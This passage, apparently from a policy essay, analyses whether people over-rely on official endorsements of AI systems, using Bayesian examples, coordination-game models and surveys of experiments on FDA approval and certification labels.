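People rely on an endorsement only when they act on the belief it gives them. Suppose the firm with the tool for pharmacists would have to spend $20,000 to test the model itself, and would lose $500,000 if a flawed model reached its customers. Assume, generously, that its own tests would catch any flaw. At a risk of 11.6%, testing prevents an average loss of about $58,000, so it is worth the money. At 1.3%, it prevents an average loss of only $6,500, so a firm that shares the second reader's assumption will skip it. If the risk is actually 11.6%, this excess reliance costs the firm about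 $38,000 on average. If testing cost only $5,000, the firm would test under either belief, and its mistake about the government's test would do no harm.

People may misjudge an endorsement most when it rests on the least scrutiny. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) studied a controlled experiment, betting markets and financial markets. In all of them, people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. They favour the explanation that people have only a hazy sense of how informative a signal is. If so, people will tend to treat a pledge and a demanding test as more alike than they are, giving the pledge too much credit and the test too little.

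### What was tested, and when

The example assumed that the government tested for the flaws the reader cares about. Often it won't have. The pharmacists' firm, for instance, may need sound advice about drug doses but have only the result of a cyber test. If 90% of models with sound dose advice pass the cyber test, and 88% of models with bad dose advice pass it too, a pass raises the probability that the model's dose advice is sound from 0.800 to 0.804. Even if the cyber test is excellent, the firm should act almost exactly as it would have without the result.

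People seem to carry their trust in an AI system from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The system had a different fixed accuracy in each task. For every 10 points higher that someone estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error because, they argue, a rational user would start afresh. That seems a little strict, since a company that builds a good grammar checker may well be good at other things. Still, 3 or 4 points in 10 is a large effect between tasks as different as grammar checking and travel planning, and the same habit would lead people to let a cybersecurity result affect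 how much they trust a system in medicine.

Within each task of the same experiment, however, people moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. A reader that cautious would end up below 0.88 in the worked example and would rely too little on the endorsement. This result fits poorly with the research on weak signals, since a single right or wrong answer is fairly weak evidence about a system's accuracy. The difference may be because these participants watched the system succeed and fail for themselves, whereas the audience for an endorsement gets a conclusion from somebody else. The result is still a reason not to assume that people overreact to evidence in general.

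Test results also go out of date. A developer can change a model's training, its safeguards or the tools it can use without changing the product's name. Suppose there is a 20% chance that changes since the test have made the result irrelevant. The justified belief is then a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on 0.88 and 20% on 0.80, or about 0.87. The loss is small only because the test added little. After a strict test that had justified 0.99, the same 20% chance would lower the figure to 0.95 and multiply the remaining risk by almost four. Readers can't make this correction if the endorsement has no date or version number, and Google's argument over whether its upgraded Deep Think was still the old Gemini 3 Pro shows that even a version number may not settle whether the model has changed.

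### The same report under two letterheads

Two test reports could be identical except that one carries a government's letterhead and the other a private laboratory's. Both describe the same attacks, run for the same number of hours, with the same results. If a customer who reads the government's report launches without further checks, while an equally careful customer who reads the laboratory's report spends another week testing, the letterhead must account for the difference. That difference is excess reliance unless the government is the better tester.

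The exception matters because most readers see only a summary and have to guess how well the testers did their work. The letterhead can help them guess, since a laboratory that depends on the developer's fees might be tempted to overlook problems, and government testers may know about attacks that no private firm has seen. Suppose 60% of flawed models pass the laboratory's tests and 50% pass the government's. The laboratory's pass then justifies confidence of 0.86 and the government's 0.88, so a customer has good reason to give the government's copy 2 points more. A customer whose confidence rises from 0.86 to 0.95 on seeing the government letterhead has added about 9 points, roughly 7 more than the difference in testing justifies.

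Whether the government or a private evaluator is the better judge depends on the facts of each case. A well-funded private evaluator with weeks of access to a company's internal systems could easily judge some risks better than CAISSI, and its endorsement would then deserve more weight.

A customer might also prefer the government's copy because it would look better in court or because a client insists on it. These can be good business reasons, but they have no bearing on whether the model works. A firm that drops its own tests because of them is as exposed to a bad model as a firm that was naive.

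### Deferring to officials

All this may seem to ask too much of ordinary people. Almost nobody can find out how many flawed models pass a government test, and the woman who wants an AI agent to pay her bills has better things to do than try. She has bought cars that officials crash-tested and taken medicines that they approved, and this has served her well, so trusting officials about AI looks sensible.

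A member of the public can be sensible to trust an official endorsement and still rely on it too much. The measure of excess reliance compares what she does with the scrutiny that took place, whether or not she could have known about it. Similarly, someone who accepts a well-made forged banknote hasn't been foolish but still loses money. If she learned to trust officials from crash tests and extends that trust to a pledge that involved no tests, she relies on the pledge too much, and officials are best placed to prevent this.

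If the public should defer to officials because they know best, it should also believe them about the limits of their own work. UK AISI disclaims any finding that the models it tests are safe. A person who concludes from one of its tests that the government has found a model safe is therefore contradicting the experts about what their own work shows, the one point on which their authority is beyond dispute.

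Deferring equally to all endorsements also leads readers to rely too little on real tests. Suppose a reader knows that half of all official endorsements are empty pledges and half are tests like the one in the example, but can't tell which is which. The best single figure for any endorsed model is then 0.84. This is too high for a model with only a pledge behind it and too low for one that passed a test, so the reader relies too much on the first and too little on the second, which wastes some of the value of the testing. A government that wants people to take its tests seriously therefore has a reason to make clear which endorsements rest on them.

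### When it pays to do what others do

The analysis so far has assumed that each reader decides alone, but companies often have reasons to make the same choice as others. A firm that builds on the same model as its competitors may find it easier to hire engineers who know the model, and if the model turns out badly, the firm can point out that everyone else chose it too. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that such motives can make people rely too heavily on public information even when nobody misunderstands it. They wrote about financial markets and central banks, but the mathematics is general.

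In the model, each person wants to choose a number close to both an unknown truth and the numbers other people choose. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also sees a private one. The public signal has precision *a* and each private signal has precision *b*, where precision is one divided by the variance of the signal's error. The weight a person puts on matching others is *r*, which runs from 0, for someone who cares only about the truth, towards 1, for someone who cares only about matching the others.

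A person who wanted only the best estimate of the truth would give the public signal a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and their own signal the rest. Morris and Shin prove that when everyone responds sensibly to everyone else, the weight on the public signal is instead

*a* / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*))

which is larger whenever *r* is above zero. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, the public signal gets a weight of 0.67, although its accuracy merits only 0.50.

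The extra weight builds up in steps. Suppose everyone splits the weight evenly between the public signal and their private one. I know that the others have seen the public signal, but I can only guess at their private ones, so the public signal is my best clue to what they will do. Since I want to be near them, I raise its weight to 0.625. If everyone else does the same, my best weight rises to about 0.656. Each further round adds less, and the weight settles at two-thirds.

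Software firms can take the place of the traders in this example. An official endorsement suggests that a model deserves 90 out of 100, while a firm's own tests, which are equally precise, suggest 60. The evidence warrants an estimate of 75, and that is what the firm believes. With *r* at 0.5, however, it will act as if the score were 80. It relies on the model more than its own estimate would justify because it expects its rivals to do the same. Better information about the government's test wouldn't change this, since the firm already has that information.

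Relying on an endorsement instead of private tests matters more for a whole industry than for one firm. When a thousand firms run their own tests, some results are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel out. An error in the endorsement affects all thousand firms at once. Morris and Shin add that private information loses some of its value when people give it less weight, so they have less reason to acquire it. This gives a firm another reason not to spend three weeks on its own tests.

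How much of this applies depends on *r*. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) extends the basic point that people's choices become more sensitive to public information when they gain by acting alike to a wide class of economic situations. The woman with the bank login gains almost nothing by matching other users, so the formula gives her roughly the accurate weight. In markets where firms profit from being different, Morris and Shin find the opposite error, in which people rely too heavily on their private information.

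Many readers took the 2002 article as a case against transparency, because it also showed that more precise public information can leave people worse off. Svensson (2006) accepted the formula for the weights but showed that this harm is rare. More precise public information does harm only if *r* is above 0.5 and, even in the worst case (*r* = 0.75), only if the public signal is less than one-eighth as precise as the private one. If the two are equally precise, people are always better off with the public signal than without it. In the example with *r* at 0.5, the public signal cuts the average squared error from 1.00 to 0.56, and perfect weighting would have cut it to 0.50.

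For central banks this is a strong reply, since, as Svensson points out, they spend far more on economic data than any private forecaster does. It is weaker for AI, because a cyber test contains almost no information about dose advice, while a firm that has spent three weeks on dose questions knows a good deal. If the endorsement is one-tenth as precise as the firm's own tests and *r* is 0.75, accuracy alone would give the endorsement a weight of 0.09. The pull to conform raises this weight to 0.29, and the average squared error rises to 1.33, a third more than with no endorsement. So Svensson's defence holds for thorough official tests of the right thing, but may not hold for thin or irrelevant ones. This result also assumes that every firm knows how little information the endorsement contains, and firms that overrate it will do worse.

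Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in a rejoinder but raised a further problem. In the original model, public and private errors are unrelated. If both signals share a mistake, a more precise public signal can do more harm than a less precise one whose errors are independent. AI testing looks vulnerable because a government and a software firm that use the same popular benchmark will miss the same faults. The firm may take their agreement as confirmation.

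James and Lawler (2007) reached a more radical conclusion in response to the article. In their model, the central bank can act on its information as well as announce it, and it should always keep the information to itself. The nearest parallel in AI is an agency that gets a fault fixed and says nothing. But the result is a poor argument for secret testing, because a central bank sets its own policy, whereas CAISSI depends on the developer to act, and publicity may help persuade the developer.

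In the laboratory, people overweight public information, but by less than the theory predicts. In *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, Cornand and Heinemann (2010) recruited 288 people, mostly students in Strasbourg, and randomly paired them to guess a hidden number between 50 and 450. Each person saw a hint shared with their partner and a private one, both within 10 of the true number. When the payoff depended only on accuracy, people gave the two hints equal weight, as they should. When half of it depended on matching the partner, they gave the shared hint more weight, but less than the predicted 0.67. Their behaviour was closer to the second step of the reasoning above, at 0.625, as if most people think about what others will do but don't carry that reasoning through to the end.

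### Choosing among good and bad AI systems

The hints in that experiment were about an abstract number, whereas *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use incomplete information about AI systems and compared their choices with a Bayesian model. The 330 participants, recruited online, each faced 30 decisions about whether a skin lesion was malignant, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for a correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, which economists call lemons, were right 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

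Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label for each system, which resembles a partial endorsement. Every good system had a high label, but so did a third of the lemons, because they had done well in testing and then failed in use. A low label therefore meant the system was a lemon, while the reliability of a high label depended on how many lemons were in the pool. A system with a high label had a 0.875 probability of being good when the pool contained three lemons, but only 0.25 when it contained nine.

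The table shows how often people who delegated a decision gave it to a lemon, next to the rate for someone who picked at random among the highly rated systems.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Names only | Accuracy labels | Random pick among highly rated systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

With three or six lemons, the labels clearly helped. People avoided most of the bad systems they could have recognised and earned significantly more. The 5.5% is better than the labels alone can explain. With nine lemons, the labels helped much less, and earnings hardly rose. By Erlei and colleagues' own Bayesian formula, people's lemon rates were about 1 point too high with six lemons and about 10 points too high with nine. They report gaps of 15 and 55 points because they compare these rates with the share of highly rated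 lemons in the whole pool.

People made a larger mistake in deciding whether to use an AI system at all. According to the earlier research on which the experiment relied, unaided people get these tasks right about 55% of the time. With nine lemons, even a highly rated system would be right only about 34% of the time, so people should have made nearly every decision themselves, but they delegated about a third. With three lemons, a highly rated system would be right about 81% of the time, yet people delegated only about 60% of decisions. The labels did not significantly change these rates. People used the labels to choose between systems but seem to have decided whether to delegate on other grounds.

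Thirty further participants faced nine lemons with full information and could identify the one good system with certainty. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, which cost them 147 coins on average. People can therefore remain reluctant to rely on AI even when an endorsement is perfect, and any explanation of excess reliance must also account for those who would gain by relying more.

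This experiment didn't involve a government, and its participants had advantages that the public lacks. They knew what share of lemons got a high label, and they learned after each decision whether they were right. Most importantly, they saw the low labels, which identified two-thirds of the lemons with certainty and let them work out how many lemons were in the pool. Official testers of AI models rarely publish anything comparable, so a customer who hears that one model did well usually can't tell how many others did badly.

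## Experiments on official approval and trust in AI

The accuracy labels in that experiment had no named issuer. Other researchers have labelled an AI system as approved by a named regulator, hospital or foundation, and measured whether people then trust the system more or say they would use it. Much of this work comes from medicine, because patients in the United States already know the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval well. The FDA regulates drugs and medical devices there and has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI.

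### FDA approval

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine going to a clinic with a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth would photograph the rash, and an AI model would offer a first diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits, chose one from each pair and rated how much they would trust the diagnosis in each visit. The visits cost the same but differed at random in six ways, such as whether the FDA had approved the AI and how well it performed compared with doctors. The researchers used the 36,000 descriptions to estimate each feature's average effect on people's choices.

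| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
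| AI as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |

An effect of 11.1 points means people chose about 56% of the visits with FDA approval and about 44% of those without it. Their trust ratings followed much the same pattern.

Bracic and colleagues emphasise that performance mattered most, and that beating a specialist counted for nearly three times as much as FDA approval. That figure is measured against an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which few patients would want. Improving from a general practitioner's level to a specialist's added only 5.7 points, and beating the specialist added another 7.7. FDA approval added more than either step. If the effects are additive, an approved AI at a general practitioner's level would be almost as attractive as an unapproved one that beats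 specialists.

Approval changed people's choices even though the description already included the AI's performance. They may have liked the FDA's name for its own sake. They may equally have wondered who measured the performance or assumed that the FDA had looked into other risks, either of which would be a good reason to prefer the approved system. The experiment can't distinguish between these motives.

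The result for the Mayo Clinic, a famous non-profit hospital group, is more revealing because FDA approval did no better than Mayo's. If people gave an approval extra credit merely because it came from the government, the FDA should have done better. But respondents may have thought Mayo's doctors better judges of a rash and still given the FDA some credit for being official, so that the two effects cancelled out. Certification by the local hospital counted least, although that hospital is best placed to see whether the AI works on its own patients.

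The descriptions also told respondents when the FDA had not approved an AI. Some respondents probably took this to mean that the system had failed a review or was illegal, so part of the 11.1 points may be a penalty for lacking approval. Outside the experiment, as Bracic and colleagues acknowledge, patients rarely hear anything about who has checked a medical AI.

Disclosing a weakness in the training data, on the other hand, made little difference. Respondents chose an AI whose training data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people about as often as one with no description of its data. They may have assumed that the undescribed data was no better, or not seen why the imbalance mattered.

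People who prefer an approved AI might still double-check what it tells them. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) asked about this directly in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*. They recruited 340 patients through an American registry of health research volunteers and showed them labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Eight pieces of information varied between labels, including the app's accuracy and whether a regulator had approved it.

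In one part of the study, participants compared 16 pairs of labels. Regulatory approval made them 19.3 points more likely to pick a device as the one they would trust more, compared with 16.6 points for high accuracy. When they were asked which device they would rather use, approval added 13.3 points and ranked fourth, behind a check of the results by their own doctor, an explanation of what the AI added to usual care, and high accuracy. An endorsement from medical experts added only 7.3 points to trust and 9.0 to use. Official approval therefore had a larger effect than private endorsement here, though unnamed experts are a weaker comparison than the Mayo Clinic.

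In the other part, participants each rated four labels, shown one at a time, as patients would usually see them. Zhu and colleagues report that approval multiplied the odds of saying one would seek a second opinion by 0.63, which would lower a two-thirds chance to about 56%. Approval also multiplied the odds of having doubts about the device by 0.61. It multiplied the odds of intending to use the device by 1.73, which would raise a 50% chance to about 63%.

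A second opinion is a precaution, so this is fairly direct evidence that official approval makes people more willing to give one up. However, participants only predicted what they would do, and none received a real warning from a watch.

The effect on trust in the app's results was smaller and could be due to chance (odds ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.64). People became more willing to use the device and skip a second opinion, but not clearly more likely to say they trusted it. This difference may arise partly because Zhu and colleagues adjusted these figures for how credible and informative people found the label. Approval had itself made the label seem more credible and complete, so the adjustment probably removed some of approval's effect.

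Approval had its largest effect on whether people felt well informed. It doubled the odds that they would say the label gave them all the information they needed, but it did not clearly help them decide whether to use the device. Feeling fully informed could be reasonable, since every label also gave accuracy figures and approval may have been the only other thing people wanted to know. But people who feel fully informed have less reason to ask more questions.

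In this study, approval raised the chance of choosing to use a device by 19.9 points among participants with high health literacy, but by only 5.8 points among those with low health literacy. The first group may know better what a regulator's approval involves. They may also have read the labels more closely, because accuracy figures had a larger effect on their choices too (21.4 points against 7.7). The participants as a whole were unusual, since 78% had at least a bachelor's degree and people who volunteer for medical research probably trust medicine more than most.

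People also say they want official approval when they aren't asked to choose between devices. *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval of AI-Based Clinical Decision* (Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2023 survey in which 982 American adults imagined that they had diabetes and that their doctor used an AI tool to look for damage in images of their eyes. Of these, 67% said it was "fairly" or "very" true that FDA approval of the tool mattered. *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth* (Ryan, Hogg and colleagues, 2025) found that endorsements from health professionals and regulators were among the things that influenced the trust of 21 young adults who already used health apps.

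Carmona Clavijo and colleagues found that people who were more comfortable with the tool were more likely to call FDA approval important, the reverse of what they had expected. Each extra point of comfort on a four-point scale went with 44% higher odds of doing so. They suggest that even comfortable users may treat FDA approval as a stand-in for safety and effectiveness. All these questions used the same scale, from "not at all true" to "very true", so the link could also arise because some people tend to agree with any survey statement. A survey of this kind also measures how much people want approval, not what they do once a tool has it.

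### Certification labels

Outside medicine, few AI products need official approval before they go on sale. The nearest equivalent is a certification label, which an outside body awards to products that meet its criteria. The label lets customers see at a glance the result of an audit that most of them will never read.

In an early test, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 adults in Switzerland, matched to the census by age and sex. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), then rated their trust in each and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100. They then read about a label and rated the same systems again, this time assuming the systems had earned it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from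 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use them rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points, respectively.

The label was a real one that the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, had developed for digital services in general. To earn it, a service has to pass an audit against 35 criteria in four areas: security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Reliability here means things such as keeping the service running. The audit does not measure how often an AI gives the right answer, but trust still rose for uses such as medical diagnosis, where a wrong answer is surely the main worry. Privacy is a legitimate part of trust, so some increase made sense. But several of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed separately noticed that the label did not cover accuracy, and some feared that leaving out accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

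The design probably inflated the effect. Everyone rated the systems twice with an explanation of the label in between, so participants could easily guess that the researchers expected a higher second score. The study had no control group that rated the systems twice without the label, so it could not measure how much ratings would have changed anyway.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing a label to some people and not to others. In their first experiment, 128 people, most of them in Germany, imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides whom to interview. The label raised their intention to use such systems by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. A second experiment, with 232 people, compared two designs. A plain label raised intention by 2.2 points, and a fuller one that listed seven European requirements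 for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5.

These effects are very large, and they come from participants recruited through social media and direct messages. In the third experiment, whose 846 participants roughly matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, the fuller label raised intention by only about 0.6 points. This is the smallest effect, but it is probably the most reliable estimate because it comes from the best sample.

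The third experiment also showed how labels affect products that don't have them. Participants rated two AI systems in turn. One group saw a label on only the first system, and the other group saw no labels.

| Average rating out of 7 | Label on the first system | No labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the competence of the first system | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| Intention to use the first system | 4.04 | 3.40 |
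| Trust in the competence of the second system | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Intention to use the second system | 3.03 | 3.32 |

People who had just seen a labelled system marked the unlabelled one down by about 0.3 points. This would be sensible if most good systems had a label, since a missing one would then be a bad sign, but it would be unfair to a developer who never had the chance to apply. A small company with a careful product might likewise look worse because it has no testing agreement with CAISSI.

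The label's effect did not depend on whether the AI was deciding on job and university applications or recommending music and television series. Scharowski and colleagues had found a somewhat larger effect where the stakes were high. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people use a label as a shortcut and assume that whoever awarded it has already taken the risks into account. That assumption would often be wrong. The Swiss foundation, for example, applies the same catalogue of criteria to a chatbot and a loan system.

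In the third experiment, participants read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after experts checked the product, and that an expert group set up by the European Commission had proposed the criteria. This combination of private checking and an official standard is close to how some governments now want to supervise AI. Everyone who saw the label also read about the Commission, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the official connection.

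### Trust in the issuer

Many people distrust their government, so its approval might not increase their trust in AI, and might even put them off. Older surveys seem to support this. Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, cite a 2019 American survey in which people trusted the government least to develop AI, behind universities, the military, technology companies and non-profits. They also cite a 2021 survey of 6,054 people in five countries. Universities were again the most trusted, this time to govern AI as well as develop it, and governments and commercial organisations were the least trusted. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and neither included a question about who should check AI systems built by others.

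Blösser and Weihrauch asked 404 British adults about certifying AI systems for eight uses, such as reading medical scans and setting mortgage rates. A quarter of the participants said how far they would approve if the government certified the systems. The others judged certification by a non-governmental organisation, certification by a commercial auditor, or the company's own declaration that it met the standard. The same international rules would apply in every case. The researchers chose Britain because they judged it to have the lowest trust in government in Europe, so any preference for a government certifier would be hard to dismiss.

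The government scored highest, at 4.79 out of 7, followed by the non-governmental organisation (4.47), the commercial auditor (4.19) and the company's own declaration (4.17). The government's lead was statistically significant over the auditor and the company's declaration, but not over the non-governmental organisation. This lead was limited to health and public safety. People had no clear favourite for mortgages, insurance, pensions and social housing.

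People can therefore distrust the government in general and still prefer it to the alternatives for certifying AI. The preference is mild, since 4 is the midpoint of the scale. People who think the government should certify AI may well still check everything themselves.

The more relevant result for private AI audits is that the commercial auditor and the company's own declaration received practically identical scores. Blösser and Weihrauch think that participants may not have understood how the two processes differ. The format may also explain part of it, since the differences between certifiers were larger in a pilot study where 302 people rated every kind. People seem better at telling strong assurance from weak when they can compare the two, which would fit the finding that they have only a vague sense of how informative a signal is. News readers, however, normally hear about one endorsement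 at a time.

The format may also explain why the people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed felt so strongly about independence. They had an hour or more to think about it, and someone skimming a headline is unlikely to consider it in such detail. The interviewees said that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they certify, and one wanted a non-governmental organisation with no vested interest to run the label.

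Political party seems to matter in the United States. In the survey that Carmona Clavijo and colleagues analysed, Republicans had 0.43 times the odds of Democrats of calling FDA approval important, after adjustment for age, education, comfort with AI and other differences. If a Democrat had a 75% chance of saying so, an otherwise similar Republican would have a chance of about 56%. Independents fell in between. The odds were also roughly half as high for Black and Hispanic respondents as for white ones. Even in the more sceptical groups, many people want the approval.

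Those answers date from 2023, when a Democrat was president. Americans tend to trust federal agencies more when their own party holds the White House, so the gap may have narrowed or reversed since. Blösser and Weihrauch found no significant effect of political orientation in Britain, but they included it only as a control variable, which is a weak test of whether left-wing and right-wing people prefer different certifiers.

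*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on distrust. It tested several kinds of seal on AI systems and found that they had no general effect on trust, but raised it among participants who trusted the issuing institution. This pattern makes sense, but it is a correlation, because the researchers could not randomly assign trust in the issuer, and people who trust institutions may also be readier to trust AI. Participants most wanted verification for an AI system, although they understood verification seals least.

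If this pattern holds for governments, an average effect can hide large differences between people. Suppose that 40% of people trust the agency that tested a model, that its approval makes them 20 percentage points more likely to use the model, and that everyone else ignores it. The average effect is then 8 points, which looks modest. Widespread distrust would reduce the number of people who rely on an endorsement, but it would not make the rest more careful or protect someone who gives an AI agent her bank login because she trusts the agency that tested it.

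Approval did not lower average trust in an AI system in any of these experiments. It may have lowered some individuals' trust, which averages would not reveal. The endorsers were also fairly uncontroversial, such as regulators, hospitals and foundations. A pledge that a president signs in person, like the White House Accord, would presumably divide people much more sharply by party, but none of the experiments tested one.

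### What happens when people use the system

In nearly all these experiments, people judged a system they never used. *Certified But Imperfect*, by the consultancy OwnYourAI, summarizes an exception, a 2026 experiment led by the researcher who studied the seals. In it, 644 people worked online with an AI system that helped them identify bacterial infestation. The system was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable.

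Before using the system, people trusted it more if it was certified (3.53 against 3.19) and said they would be less vigilant with it (3.67 against 3.87). Once they had used it, certification no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance, and whether the system had worked mattered most. A certificate could even harm the developer's reputation, because a certified system that performed badly fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, and this disappointment lowered their trust.

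This is encouraging because it suggests that people stop relying on an endorsement when they see evidence against it. But they can't always see such evidence. Someone who uses an AI agent to pay bills will soon notice if it misreads the amounts. If a malicious email can trick the agent once in 10,000 messages, she will learn almost nothing about that danger from months of good service, and the early effect of the endorsement may never wear off. Ordinary customers will never observe the most severe risks in developers' safety frameworks, such as help with biological weapons.

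Experience also comes too late for some decisions. The firm with the tool for pharmacists has to decide whether to test the model before launch, when a certificate has the most influence. If the firm learns from use that the model gives bad advice about doses, its customers will already have received that advice.

OwnYourAI also reports that certification improved people's reliance on the AI, especially when the system was unreliable. The measure is how often people followed the AI's advice when it was correct, so somebody who accepted everything the system said would get a perfect score. Detecting excess reliance would also require counting how often people accepted wrong advice. The improvement does show that certification can help people who would otherwise ignore a useful system, and the experiment with good and bad AI systems found many such people.

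### Why more reliance may not be too much

Whether reliance is excessive depends on the scrutiny behind the approval, and most of these experiments involved no actual scrutiny. The experiment about the rash had no real rash, AI or FDA review, so no choice could be a mistake. Preferring the approved system was sensible for respondents who thought approval carried some information, since nothing else distinguished the two visits.

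The Swiss results show how much depends on the missing facts. Suppose a trust rating of 49.4 out of 100 means a belief of 0.494 that the system is sound. Bayes' rule allows that belief to rise to 0.585 if sound systems are about 1.45 times as likely as flawed ones to earn the label. The decent but imperfect test in the worked example had a ratio of 1.9, so people whose trust rose by only 9 points after a similar test would be relying on it too little. If any company could buy the label, the ratio would be 1 and none of the rise would be justified.

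Experts seem to recognise more readily than other people that a certificate's worth depends on how robust the certification process is. OwnYourAI summarises another study, with more than 30 interviews, in which lay users took certification as a clear reason for trust, while experts were more sceptical and wanted to know how robust the process was.

Erlei and colleagues could compare people's choices with a right answer, which the FDA experiments could not do, but their labels carried no official name like the FDA's. To find out whether official endorsement causes excess reliance, researchers would need an experiment with both a right answer and a well-known official name.

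Future experiments would also have to study systems closer to frontier AI. None of these experiments tested a government's endorsement of a developer's safety framework, model card or audit. They involved systems that diagnosed a rash, watched for an irregular heartbeat or sorted job applications. Patients who give FDA approval some weight are also responding to an agency that reviews evidence about a specific device and can refuse to authorise it, a power CAISSI lacks.

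This difference could make official approval either more or less persuasive. Few people have heard of CAISI, so its name may impress them less than the FDA's, and many have used chatbots enough to form their own opinion. But the respondents with the rash knew whether the AI was better than a specialist. No single figure gives that comparison for a general-purpose model, and people with less information may rely more on the government's involvement.

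Researchers could test without much difficulty whether people distinguish between a government's agreement to test an AI agent and tests it has already run. They could describe the same agent to two groups and tell both that a government centre had worked with its developer. One group would read that the centre had signed a testing agreement but had not yet run any tests, and the other that its staff had spent six weeks trying to make the agent misuse a customer's bank account. If both groups were equally willing to give the agent their bank logins without a spending limit, the first group would be treating a signed agreement as if it were a demanding test.

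## What people think approval means, and whether disclaimers help

People can also misunderstand what a real approval means. This is easiest to study with medicines, because American law sets out what the FDA must find before it approves a drug, and researchers can use surveys to compare that standard with what people believe. The maker must provide substantial evidence that the drug works, and the agency must judge that its benefits outweigh its risks. A drug with a small benefit can meet that standard, and so can one with dangerous side effects if the disease is bad enough.

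### What people believe about FDA approval

Many people think the standard for FDA approval is much higher than it is. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* summarises a 2011 trial by Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin of Dartmouth College. Of 2,944 American adults, 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

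*FDA Survey Finds Americans Don't Really Understand Drug Approvals* (Brennan, 2019) describes an FDA survey of 1,744 adults. More than half knew that approved drugs have benefits that outweigh their risks, but only 25% recognised that an approved drug won't necessarily help most people who take it, and 17.5% thought it would cure the condition. So at least a quarter of respondents knew roughly what the standard is but did not see what it implies. Teaching people the definition of an approval may not be enough to correct what they expect from it.

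People also think the FDA approves things it doesn't. In the same survey, 31% thought the agency approves drug advertisements aimed at the public. A quarter thought it approves dietary supplements, and another quarter didn't know. Supplement makers don't need the agency's approval before they sell their products.

Professionals do better, though not on everything. *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* found that 91% of the pharmacists who responded knew that approval typically means a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, but 83% wrongly thought that approval requires clinically significant results, statistically significant results or both. Marking all of those answers wrong is a little harsh, since the FDA normally does expect statistically significant results. The response rate was also low, with fewer than one in ten of the invited pharmacists taking part.

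People also don't all err in the same direction. In interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, some cancer patients assumed that an approved drug "helps most people" or works better than the standard treatment. Others were more guarded, and one pointed out that an approved drug might not be right for them. Almost all knew that the FDA approves cancer drugs, but few knew that it has several routes to approval, some requiring less evidence than others.

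The FDA's "breakthrough" label makes the problem worse. Since 2012 the agency has been able to give it to a drug on preliminary evidence that the drug may be much better than existing treatments for a serious disease. Tamar Krishnamurti, Baruch Fischhoff, Schwartz and Woloshin tested the word in *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015). Each participant read one of five short descriptions of a lung cancer drug that the FDA had approved because it shrank tumours. The plainest version mentioned that the drug met the breakthrough criteria but did not use the word. Another version added "breakthrough", and a third added "promising".

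Either word roughly doubled the share of people who rated the drug very or completely effective, from 11% to between 23% and 25%, according to Medical Xpress' *Word 'breakthrough' dramatically affects perceptions of a new drug's effectiveness* (2015). The share who thought the evidence was strong rose from 43% to around 60%. Of those who read "breakthrough", 31% wrongly believed the drug had been proven to save lives.

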